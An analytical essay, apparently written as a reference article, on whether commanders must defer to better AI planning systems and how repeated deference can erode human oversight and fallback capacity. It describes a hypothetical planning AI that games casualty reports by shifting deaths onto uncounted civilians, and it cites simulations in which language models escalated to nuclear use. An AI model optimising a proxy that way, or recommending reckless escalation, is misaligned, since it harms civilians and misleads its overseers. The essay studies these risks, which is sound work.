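# Duties to Defer to AI in War and the Cumulative Loss of Human Control

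## The choice between following and overruling a better machine adviser

A duty to defer to AI in war is the supposed obligation of a military leader to follow the recommendations of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that plans operations better than people do, even when the leader disagrees. The argument for it is that if the system's plans lead to fewer deaths, a leader who rejects them lets people die whom those plans would have saved. The subject draws on military ethics, research into how people use automated advice, and the study of how people might lose control of AI systems. The question is difficult because leaders face this choice many times, and a habit of deferring may affect an army in ways that no single act of deferring does.

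A brigade commander has to relieve a town under shellfire. She prefers plan A, which sends the column up the main road tonight. The AI system on her staff recommends plan B, which is to wait thirty hours and go round through the hills. Over two years the system's plans have, on the whole, turned out better than her staff's. If she chooses A and the system is right, soldiers die on a road she could have kept them off. If she chooses B and her own judgment was right, townspeople die in thirty more hours of shelling, and so perhaps do farmers in hill villages that the war had not yet reached. Each plan endangers people who would be safer under the other, and hardly any of them have a say. The commander will never see how the plan she rejected would have gone.

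Suppose her command makes 1,000 planning decisions a year in which the staff's plan and the AI's differ, and that following the AI saves an average of half a life per decision, counting both soldiers and civilians. Deferring every time would then save 500 lives a year. These numbers are invented to make the trade-offs countable. How much better real systems plan than real staffs is a separate, empirical question.

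An average gain of half a life per decision can include some decisions in which the AI's plan is worse. Suppose that out of every ten decisions, six end the same way under either plan, three go better by three lives each under the AI's plan, and one goes worse by four. That nets five lives per ten decisions, as the example requires. Over the year, 900 people live who would have died under the staff's plans, and 400 die who would have lived. The commander cannot tell beforehand which decisions will go worse. If her staff could identify all of them, overriding the AI in just those cases would save another 400 lives, almost as many as the 500 saved by always following the AI.

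### Advising, deferring and delegating

An AI system *advises* when its output is one consideration among others. For example, it might compare three river crossings by fuel and exposure, and the commander might pick the slowest because she promised a local mayor she would stay out of his town. A commander *defers* when she follows the AI's recommendation against her own judgment, as when it recommends the hills and she sends the column that way though she still thinks the road is better. She *overrides* the AI when she rejects its recommendation and takes the road.

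To *delegate* is to let the AI's output settle a kind of decision as a standing arrangement. A headquarters delegates convoy routing if it orders that the system's routes go straight to the drivers without an officer checking them first. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as more than handing out tasks, because it also assigns authority and responsibility and so affects who is accountable for the outcome. A commander who only defers to the AI keeps the authority to decide and can override it the next time. In practice the distinction is blurry, because a commander who has deferred a thousand times in a row may keep that authority only formally.

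Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command, told a conference in October 2026 that his staff ask of each task whether an AI agent may do it alone or whether it is "still something a human should check" (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). The command intends to give the agents more autonomy as they prove themselves, but Eubank said that for now a human stays in the loop for all of the work.

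Commanders may have reasons to hand work to a machine besides getting better plans. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats judgment as a resource that demanding decisions deplete and rest restores. Its example is a commander watching an adversary that is mobilising at scale but has not yet struck. She may rely on her own judgment throughout, or offload some of the analysis or decisions to systems whose workings she cannot inspect. If she offloads analysis, she is still taking advice, but offloading a class of decisions is delegation, even if she does it only because she is tired.

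### Planning software, autonomous weapons and the human signature

The system in the running example is a decision-support system. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe such systems using a standard military model of decision-making, the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Decision-support software sorts raw intelligence, assembles a picture of the situation, and generates and ranks courses of action, and then a person chooses. An autonomous weapon also carries out the action. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), gives the most often cited definition of an autonomous weapon, a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

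The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe weapons. An in-the-loop weapon, such as a pistol, does nothing until a person completes the action. A person supervises an on-the-loop weapon and can step in. An out-of-the-loop weapon finds and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. *Warfare* (2026) says the last two differ in degree, and cites the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome as cases where a person may be able to intervene but cannot match the machine's speed.

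Wood and colleagues argue that objections to one kind of system do not automatically apply to another. A common objection to autonomous weapons is that they kill without any person having chosen the killing. This does not apply to planning software, because a person approves every plan. The worries about decision support are that this person may trust automated output too readily (automation bias) or be steered by how the software frames the options. Planning software can also put far more people at risk than a single gun, because it shapes where whole columns go.

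Officials point to the human approver as the safeguard. In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and present options within seconds. The department promised in its release that the network does not select or strike targets on its own and that "commanders remain in charge of every decision".

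A signature on a plan fixes who answers for it and marks the last moment at which somebody could stop it, but leaves open whether the signer made the decision. An officer might have forty seconds to choose among three ranked options on a screen. Software has already sorted out which sensor reports to trust and which enemy movements to treat as important, and it has dropped options that she will never see. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* similarly describes AI in the department's networks as a filter on the data and on the form in which choices reach commanders. Time pressure makes this worse. Operators often have only seconds to verify a target that a computer suggests, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than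 people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, raises the possibility that under such pressure oversight becomes "more formal than meaningful in practice".

One fair reply is that commanders have always signed plans that other people built, and that human staffs also filter information, sometimes badly. *The Machine Staff*, a 2026 War on the Rocks commentary on AI in headquarters, cites an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staffs hand them unrefined data. A good machine might leave a commander better informed than a mediocre staff does. But she probably served on such a staff herself, so she knows what mistakes tired captains make, and she can call one in and question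 him.

A workable test of whether an officer made a decision herself is whether she would have noticed a bad recommendation, such as a route over a bridge the enemy blew up last week. If she would have signed whatever option the software ranked first, the software made the decision and her signature only recorded who would take the blame. In organisation studies, the "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions that a person who accepts an authority carries out without scrutiny. Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to AI agents that take orders, but it fits an officer who takes recommendations from a machine at least as well.

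### Oversight, fallback capacity and two ways of going wrong

*Oversight* is the ability to understand, question and stop what the AI recommends or does. The officer who spots the missing bridge is exercising it. *Fallback capacity* is the ability to do the task acceptably without the AI, as when jamming cuts the network and her staff can still draw up a sound plan with maps and telephones. A staff can have one ability without the other. It may plan competently by hand yet be unable to follow a machine plan that coordinates four hundred vehicles, or it may find holes in a plan quickly but be too slow to produce its own before dawn. The War on the Rocks commentary likewise lists two separate dangers, that officers trust polished output they did not build and cannot easily check, and that a staff out of practice cannot plan when the network fails or the data goes bad.

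Oversight also has to catch two kinds of failure. In *ordinary error*, the system pursues the right aim but fails to achieve it. For example, it might rely on a month-old image and route the column over a bridge that no longer stands, a mistake that fresher images would have prevented. In *misalignment*, the system pursues aims other than those its users intend. Suppose the developers trained the planning system to lower the casualty figures in official reports, which count soldiers carefully and hill farmers hardly at all. The system would then lean towards plans that shift deaths to places where they go uncounted. Plan B might be such a plan. If the army judged the system by the same reports, its record would look excellent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this as one way misalignment arises and calls it goal misspecification, meaning that the goal people give a system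 is an imperfect proxy for the one they had in mind.

Misalignment and loss of control are different. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system which robustly pursues its developers' objectives will stay controllable, but that alignment is not necessary for control, since good enough safeguards may contain a misaligned system. This gives a commander a reason to care about oversight even if she thinks misalignment is unlikely. The controllability of an aligned system should also give her little reassurance if the developers' objectives differ from her own.

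### What it means to lose control

There is no agreed definition of loss of control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, regaining control must be either impossible or extremely costly.

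The wording of the definition determines whether a recoverable failure counts as loss of control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) read the European definition as allowing for recovery, unlike most others, and propose degrees of loss of control instead. They sort scenarios by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. The mildest is *deviation* (perhaps supply software that sends fuel to the wrong depot for a day), followed by *bounded* loss of control, which people can contain at great cost, and a *strict* form as irreversible as human extinction.

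*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, and at levels of AI far below superintelligence. A brigade that can no longer plan a relief operation when its network is down has lost some control, even though its software would shut down on command.

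Loss of control can be sudden or gradual. A sudden loss would be an air-defence network that stops accepting orders and keeps firing. In a gradual loss, people's practical power to direct or revise what AI systems do declines slowly, without any single seizure of power. Over ten years, for example, a command's overrides might fall from a hundred a year to none, the staff college might drop its course in manual planning, and a minister who wants a different kind of campaign might find nobody able to design one that the generals trust. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) traces a move in the literature from treating loss of control as a threshold that a system either crosses or does not, towards treating it as a gradual process of drift and dependency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers gradual emergence more likely.

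Losses of control differ in speed and also in whether the AI resists. Researchers call the loss *active* when a system works to undermine oversight and *passive* when people stop exercising oversight, for instance because they rely on AI to make their decisions. Cumulative deference mainly threatens to cause passive loss. If the command in the example would lose 500 more lives a year by returning to human planning, regaining control might well be "extremely costly" even though every off-switch still works.

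The best-known assessments of loss of control over AI mostly leave out the gradual kind that comes from deference. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the strength of the evidence rather than a probability, but they excluded passive and delegated pathways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only active loss of control in its chapter on the subject, and Stix and colleagues exclude gradual human disempowerment as too uncertain. These assessments therefore provide little evidence for or against the risk that a headquarters becomes dependent on AI by deferring to it. Evidence on that risk has to come mainly from what happens to people who rely on machines.

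### The puzzle

A *case-level duty* is what a decision-maker owes in one decision, such as the choice between the road and the hills, judged by the stakes of that decision alone. A *policy-level duty* is what an institution owes when it sets the rules for a whole class of decisions, here all 1,000. *Systemic cost* is the harm that deferrals do beyond the individual case, by reducing human capacity or raising long-term risk. For example, a staff may forget how to plan a relief column.

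In each case, a commander seems obliged to defer to the AI, because on the evidence they have, overriding it would lead to more deaths. But repeated deferral changes what people can check and what they can do without the AI. That change may be dangerous, possibly enough to outweigh the benefits of deferring. So either some of the individual duties to defer do not hold, or together they do not add up the way they seem to.

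## The duty to defer in a single decision

The argument for following the AI starts from an ordinary military duty. A commander who sends people into danger should not expose them to more of it than the job requires. If they would be safer under the AI's plan than under her own, she seems to owe them the AI's plan. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Leaders owe the people they put at risk the least dangerous means that will do the job adequately.
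2. A way of reaching decisions is one of those means.
3. The AI is demonstrably better than the leader and her staff at decisions of this kind, so following it leads to fewer deaths.
4. Nothing else about the decision outweighs that difference.
5. So the leader must follow the AI's recommendation, even when she disagrees with it.

The conclusion follows if all four premises hold, but each of them is true of some military decisions and false of others.

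### The principle of unnecessary risk

The best-known philosophical version of the opening premise comes from the military ethicist Bradley Strawser, who defended armed drones in *Moral Predators* (2010). Under his principle of unnecessary risk, someone who orders another person to accomplish a good goal must, "other things being equal", find a way of achieving it that is just, does not "make the world worse" and does not endanger that person's life, unless the danger helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. Strawser concludes that a military has a duty to use a drone in place of a crewed aircraft for a just action if it can do so without losing significant capability, because the pilot would otherwise face an unnecessary risk.

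The principle applies only if the goal is good, so officers who fight an unjust war cannot appeal to it. The safer means must also accomplish the goal as well as the riskier one would. In the relief of the town, plan B sends the column through the hills, and it arrives thirty hours later. If the town's hospital runs out of fuel tonight, plan B does not accomplish the goal as well, and the commander may send her soldiers up the more dangerous main road without breaking the principle. A planning system that minimised losses in the column but ignored the hospital would recommend the safer route even though the result would be worse.

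The phrase "other things being equal" makes the principle a presumption. It settles what a commander should do when nothing else separates her options, but not how strong a competing consideration must be to override it. An argument for deference that relies on the principle therefore also needs the fourth premise. The clause about making the world worse is a separate limit. X may not protect Y by means that do wider damage. For example, a commander may not shield her column by poisoning a valley's water for a decade. It is harder to say whether the clause also covers damage that builds up over thousands of decisions, a question that arises only when the decisions are considered together.

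Strawser's principle is about Y, the person who receives the order. The townspeople and the hill farmers receive no orders, so the principle covers them only through its requirements about justice and the state of the world. This matters when a safer plan moves danger from one group to another. In the running example, always following the AI saves 900 people a year but leads to the deaths of 400 others. If the 900 were nearly all soldiers and the 400 nearly all farmers, the net saving would still be 500, but the command would be protecting its soldiers by sacrificing civilians. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons but refuse to base the defence on totals, because just war theory does not treat people's rights as quantities to add up. Their test is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly. A planning system needs to pass the same test before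 anyone can call its plans the least dangerous.

### Strawser's exception for autonomous weapons and Riesen's reply

Strawser saw that his principle might commit him to supporting autonomous weapons, which could take even more soldiers out of danger than drones do. He answered that strong enough reasons can override the principle, and that the "principled objections" to such weapons are strong enough. He and two co-authors later developed one such objection. They argued that fighting justly takes moral judgment, which no list of rules can capture, so a machine that only follows rules will lack it. They allowed that a weapon that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers might still be justified.

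Riesen (2022), in *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses the principle to argue against Strawser's exception. He argues that commanders expose soldiers to other risks besides death. Soldiers also come home with depression, post-traumatic stress and guilt, and some are to blame for killing the wrong people. Under his extended principle, a state should avoid exposing its soldiers to unnecessary moral, psychological and lethal risk. A state in a just war therefore has a strong reason to use any autonomous weapon that obeys the laws of war as reliably as human-controlled weapons do. The weapon does not have to fight more justly than people do, because reducing the risks to soldiers already counts in its favour. Riesen holds that opponents must outweigh this reason, but he does not reach a final verdict.

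Riesen supports the part about blame with a thought experiment in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a summary for the Blog of the APA. A drone strike would kill three terrorist leaders and three civilians. Either one commander decides, or a panel of eleven ethicists, civilians and commanders votes blind. Riesen prefers the panel even if both are equally likely to choose correctly. He thinks the same total blame is worse when one person carries it all, just as a hundred units of pain in one person are worse than one unit in each of a hundred people. When an autonomous weapon makes a mistake, its designers, testers and regulators would similarly share the blame.

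The extension does not apply well to planning software. The commander still signs the plan, so she remains the obvious person to blame, and she may now be blamed for a plan she did not fully understand. It would also be odd to give her peace of mind much weight when the lives at stake are mostly other people's. Strawser's exception does not apply either, since a person approves every plan. Unless that approval has become a formality, someone who accepts his principle for drones cannot use his objection to autonomous weapons to reject the principle for planning systems.

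### Choosing a way to decide

Strawser wrote about aircraft, but commanders also choose how to make decisions, and that choice affects who dies. Suppose a commander has scouts available but picks her route by tossing a coin, which happens to land on the safe road. Her soldiers all survive, but they still have a complaint about how she decided. If soldiers can reasonably complain about a careless way of deciding, they can also complain about a careful one that is known to be worse than an available alternative.

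Treating the AI as a means changes what the evidence looks like. A helmet protects the person wearing it tonight, whereas the reliability of a way of deciding is an average over many decisions, and the commander faces only one. The AI's two-year record may consist mostly of supply runs through quiet country. If it plans those very well but does no better than her staff at relieving a town under fire, its average of half a life saved per decision hardly bears on her choice. She needs a record with enough decisions similar to this one, but the more closely past cases have to match tonight's, the fewer there will be.

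### The legal duty to take feasible precautions

The nearest legal counterpart is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of international armed conflicts. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible" to verify that their targets are military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. A more general duty of constant care applies to all military operations. In *A (Pre)cautionary Note About Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision Making*, Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross writing in a personal capacity, points out that this duty covers ground operations as well as attacks. It would therefore apply to a column passing through hill villages even if the column fired on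 nobody.

Article 57 protects civilians, whereas Strawser's principle is mainly about soldiers. Under the article, danger to a commander's own troops is one of the costs that may excuse her from a precaution. The article requires "feasible" precautions, which lawyers usually take to mean those that are practicable in light of both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers a precaution feasible when the civilian harm it prevents outweighs its military cost. For example, a slower method of analysis might halve the rate at which software wrongly marks civilians as targets. If the software is wrong about twenty of every hundred people it marks, the slower method spares ten of them. If it is wrong about one in a hundred, the slower method spares one person in every two hundred. The law might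 therefore require the delay only for the less accurate software.

Wolf also treats the choice between human analysts and AI-assisted ones as itself a precaution. In his example, the human method is slower but makes fewer mistakes, so a commander may have to accept the delay and forgo the AI. He adds that AI is not inherently more prone to mistakes than people. If the AI-assisted method were both faster and more accurate, it would serve both civilian protection and military convenience, and Wolf's reasoning would seem to require it.

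Hinds reports a legal argument that, although the law does not oblige armies to acquire sophisticated technology, it might require an army that has a decision-support system to use it when feasible. She also thinks that a commander could rarely act reasonably by relying on one system alone, especially when there is time to check other sources. A commander who followed the AI's route against a scout's report would have to defend that choice in light of everything a commander in that position could reasonably have known. So the law may well come to require commanders to consult an AI, but at present it gives little support to a duty to follow its recommendations.

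### Why consulting the AI may not be enough

The natural compromise is for the commander to give the AI's recommendation substantial weight but decide for herself. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the standard argument against this kind of compromise. On his account, one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the other would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying the authority's directives than by using her own judgment. The directive then replaces those reasons in her thinking. Raz's example is an arbitrator who has heard both sides of a dispute. A party who weighs the ruling against the claims it was based on counts those claims twice. The commander prefers the road because shells are killing people in the town. If the AI's plan already allows for the shelling, she counts the shelling twice by weighing it against the plan.

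Raz's *The Problem of Authority*, a later defence of this account, also requires that getting the answer right matter more than deciding for oneself. Someone choosing a husband may reasonably prefer to make her own mistakes, but a commander choosing a route has much less claim to do so, because other people would suffer the consequences.

Both parts of Raz's account have critics. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that the prospect of better results is the wrong kind of reason for giving someone authority. A brilliant financial adviser, for example, has no right to order a client about. The objection seems right about machines, but the argument for deference can accept it. Any duty the commander has to defer is owed not to the AI but to the soldiers and civilians, who are entitled to her best available way of deciding. Quigley, writing about obedience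 to the state, argues that if authority rests on better outcomes, an automatic habit of obeying that can give way in exceptional cases is likely to do better than treating directives as excluding all other reasons.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the debate to machines. He calls the view that an AI's output should replace the user's own reasons "AI preemptionism". The main argument for it is the track record, since mixing a person's judgment with the output of a system that reliably outperforms her risks making the result less accurate. Lange rejects the view. People who see a system succeed repeatedly may come to think it infallible and assume that it has already taken account of whatever they know. Such systems often show no hesitation before a mistake, where a human expert might. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis also no longer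 has any grounds for what she believes.

Lange instead proposes that users give the AI's output heavy weight alongside their own reasons. In practice, users defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference when the question falls outside the field in which the system was validated, when there is evidence of bias or repeated error, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when they have evidence that the system plausibly lacked.

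How much this differs from plain deference depends on how well the commander can tell the AI's bad plans from its good ones. In the running example, the AI's plan is better by three lives in each of 300 decisions a year, worse by four lives in each of 100, and no different in 600. Suppose her doubts lead her to override half of the bad plans and 30 per cent of the good ones. Her correct overrides save 200 people and her mistaken ones lose 270, so she would have done better to defer every time. If she overrode only 10 per cent of the good plans, her mistakes would lose 90 lives, and her overrides would save a net 110. Following all the good plans saves 900 lives a year and following all the bad ones loses 400, so her overrides save lives overall only if she overrides bad plans at more than 2.25 times the rate at which she overrides good ones.

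This calculation is the best reason to think that the duty could be to defer to the AI and not merely to consult it. A commander who listens to the AI and then acts on her own doubts will lose more lives than one who always follows it, unless she is fairly good at telling its bad plans from its sound ones. The calculation also shows a flaw in a common way of judging human checkers, used by Wolf, which measures the share of the software's false targets that they catch. A checker can raise that share simply by rejecting more of everything, and in the commander's case rejecting a sound plan also loses lives.

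Experiments suggest that people often lack this kind of discrimination. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. The combinations beat people working alone, but on average did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in tasks that involved choosing between options, and there were signs of gains in tasks such as writing. The results depended most on which party was stronger alone, since combining them tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. A commander who chooses between her staff's plan and one from a superior planning system is making the kind of choice where combinations did worse, with an AI that is better than the people.

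Later work with language models has found similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through difficult cases. Doctors with access scored a median of 76 per cent, only slightly above the 74 per cent scored by those without it, while GPT-4 working alone scored about 92 per cent.

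These results apply only partly to a headquarters. In many such experiments, the person and the machine see the same information, the task has a known right answer, and the participants have little experience of when the system fails. A commander may know something the system doesn't, such as a scout's report from ten minutes ago that the hill track has collapsed. An override based on that report is much more likely to be right than one based on a feeling that the hills are a bad idea. A reasonable rule would be to defer unless she can name a fact of this sort or another of Lange's grounds for doubt. Quigley's habit of obeying, with room for exceptions, is much the same. Such a rule is a duty to defer with specific exceptions, which is stricter than a duty to take the AI's advice seriously.

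### What it would take to show that the AI is better

The commander has a duty to defer only if she can tell that the AI is better. Raz's account includes such a condition, which Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains as the ability to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate. Placani criticises the condition, but it is hard to drop in the commander's case. If the AI were better but nobody could have found that out, she would not be at fault for trusting her staff.

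It is hard to find out in war whether the AI decides better than the staff, because nobody sees how the rejected plan would have gone. If the command could see both outcomes every time, it would need about 65 decisions to tell a gain of half a life per decision from no gain, using a threshold of two standard errors. In practice the best it could do would be to assign decisions at random to the AI or the staff and compare the deaths. But deaths also depend on terrain, weather and the enemy. If deaths per decision had a standard deviation of ten, the command would need about 3,200 decisions on each side to detect the same gain. At 1,000 decisions a year that would take more than six years, and by then both the software and the enemy would have changed. Even with a long and excellent record, the command would not know what the system was optimising for.

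Armies therefore look to trials. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software and military personnel produced "courses of action", alternative plans for a commander to choose from. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that the Air Force claimed after the summer's first trial that AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. In DASH-2, human staff and AI tools planned strikes on a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, described the errors as subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. The companies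 that built the tools had only two weeks to do so, and Claude expected later versions to make fewer errors.

DASH-3, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, produced the most quoted figures. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, six company teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled ship. The best tool produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

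The comparison favours the software in several ways. The 97 per cent figure is for the best of several tools, which the trial's organisers could identify only after seeing the results, whereas a commander has to rely on whichever tool her army has already bought. Col. John Ohlund, who led the trial, told Breaking Defense in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the developers had also cleaned up the data and spreadsheets and translated the written briefings into a form the software could use. The human planners received about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and had an hour to solve problems chosen to fall outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. For security reasons, the trial used unclassified substitutes for the data the planners normally work with.

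The trial also left out much of what makes planning hard. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people entered events such as airfield closures by hand. DASH-3 is therefore a weak test of whether the tools had overcome errors like the mismatched sensor in DASH-2. Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force team's model of planning, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions", a good basis that people still had to finish. The software did have an advantage that would carry over to war, because people under stress forgot or misremembered what they had read and the best tools did not.

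A more important problem than any of these faults is that the score measured only viability. According to War on the Rocks, a viable plan is one that could work given constraints such as fuel and the available forces. Such a plan may still get many people killed. The score also applies to single plans, while a commander picks from several. If a staff produces three plans, each with an independent 48 per cent chance of being viable, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one of them is. A staff that can recognise the viable plan would therefore be much closer to the machine than the scores of 48 and 97 per cent suggest. DASH-3 is good evidence that software can quickly produce workable options from well-prepared data. Showing that following the software leads to fewer deaths than following a staff would require a different kind of trial.

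The evidence is less encouraging for larger decisions, such as whether to escalate a conflict or how to answer a threat. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and none chose to give way or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when there was a deadline, so testing it only in open-ended games would have given a badly mistaken idea of how it would act under pressure.

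*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven earlier models on 400 expert-written scenarios. Some models recommended escalation significantly more often than others. The models also tended to recommend less escalatory action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. An army that replaced one model with another could therefore change the foreign-policy advice it receives without anyone having decided to.

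Neither study shows that human leaders would have done better. Payne's models played against each other, both studies used general-purpose models rather than specialised military ones, and newer models may behave differently. The studies do show that being "better at planning" covers several different abilities. Hinds makes a similar distinction for decision-support systems in general. She thinks they work best with good data and clear goals, such as when estimating a weapon's effects from test results. They do worse at predicting an enemy, who is trying to mislead them, or at open-ended judgments such as why a person is doing something. A system's success in one conflict may not carry over to another. So the third premise may be true of a command's supply routes, but nobody has good evidence that it is true in a border crisis.

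### What could outweigh the lives saved

Even when the AI is demonstrably better at the kind of decision at hand, the commander may have a moral reason to override it that a count of lives leaves out. For example, the AI's route might break her promise to keep her troops out of a hill town, though keeping a promise would rarely justify many deaths. Fairness can matter more, as when the safer plan reduces total deaths by shifting danger onto people who never agreed to bear any.

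Many plans also depend on a judgment about how to trade one kind of harm against another, such as how many soldiers' lives to risk to shorten the shelling by a day. A good record at finding routes does not make a system an authority on that trade. The argument for deference is strongest when the commander and her superiors have settled the aims and limits, and the AI only has to find the best way to meet them. If the system weighs soldiers against civilians differently than her government has chosen to, she can reject its plan without claiming to be the better planner.

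Some people think that those who may die are owed a decision by a person who has weighed their lives. This is a serious objection to autonomous weapons, but a weaker one to a commander deferring to AI. A commander who follows the AI because she believes that more people will live is acting for a good reason and taking responsibility for the choice, though she may not understand why the plan is better. Patients often follow a surgeon's advice without understanding why it is best, but they consent to their operations, whereas hill farmers do not consent to the commander's plan.

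She may also have options besides following the AI or overruling it. If she has an hour to spare, she can send a scout, ask for a second analysis, or enter the news about the hospital and run the system again. Hinds's point about checking other sources applies here morally as well as legally. She has to choose between deferring and overriding only when the time for such checks runs out.

In many decisions none of these exceptions applies. An officer has to route a fuel convoy across well-mapped country. Her army has tested the system on hundreds of similar convoys under realistic conditions, she has no information that it lacks, and the trucks must leave within minutes. If she rejects the system's route because she dislikes taking directions from a computer, and a driver dies, his family has a legitimate complaint against her. In a headquarters that makes 1,000 planning decisions a year,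 cases like this could come up almost every day.

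## How each delegation makes the next one harder to refuse or undo

A choice that comes up almost every day tends to become a standing arrangement. An officer who follows the system's convoy routes every morning will eventually ask why she still has to check them, and her headquarters may then delegate routing altogether. Delegating one kind of decision can change what the command is able to do about the next, so it may not be able to judge each delegation separately on its merits.

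A *ratchet* is a process in which each step makes the next more likely and going back harder. Suppose the command in the running example defers for three years, and its staff, who now rarely plan anything themselves, get worse at planning. Because their plans are worse, following the software now saves 0.7 lives per decision, up from 0.5, even though the software has not improved. Returning to human planning would lead to 700 more deaths in the first year, compared with 500 at the start. Earlier deference has therefore strengthened the duty to defer in each decision.

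### Ratchets, slippery slopes, arms races and habits

The nearest familiar idea is the slippery slope. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), Eugene Volokh uses the term for cases in law and politics where a decision someone finds appealing materially raises the chance that others will later make a decision she opposes. His main example is a legislator who likes gun registration but fears it will lead to confiscation.

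Volokh describes six routes from gun registration to confiscation. Registration might persuade people that owning a gun is a privilege, pass as one of many small changes that nobody bothers to fight, or give gun-control campaigners momentum. It might discourage people from buying guns, leaving fewer voters who would resist. It would also show the police which houses to search, and might provide the legal grounds for searching them. Volokh finds only the last two routes fairly plausible in this case, and points out that registration could also rouse gun owners and make confiscation less likely. Anyone who claims that one delegation to AI leads to another likewise has to identify the route.

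A slippery slope is a prediction that one decision will lead to a later one that somebody already fears. It doesn't imply that the first decision will be hard to undo, since legislators might repeal gun registration a year later without much trouble. A ratchet can operate even if nobody fears the outcome, and each step may be as good a decision as the first. Volokh also considers only what other people will do, not the case of people who fear their own later choices, such as a smoker who keeps no cigarettes in the house. A ratchet can bind the same commander who took the first step, because her alternatives are worse three years later.

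In an arms race, each side acts because its rival does, and both could go back fairly easily if they did so together. A ratchet makes going back hard, and it can operate even in an army that has no enemy. A habit makes repetition likely but is still easy to reverse. One way to tell a habit from a ratchet is to see whether a new commander can return to human planning. If she can do so within a week, her predecessor merely had a habit, but if the planners have left and the supply software accepts only machine-made plans, the delegation has become a ratchet.

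Ratchets are hard to demonstrate from history. Volokh would have liked to illustrate his article with real slippery slopes, but he generally found it very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another or whether the later one would have happened anyway. Similarly, an army might delegate more every year simply because its software keeps improving. Evidence for a ratchet has to show that the earlier delegations themselves made it harder to go back.

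### When overriding the AI becomes negligence

The closest worked-out argument concerns doctors. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), the law professors Froomkin and Kerr and the computer scientist Pineau assume that machines will someday diagnose some diseases demonstrably better than doctors, and ask what American malpractice law would then require.

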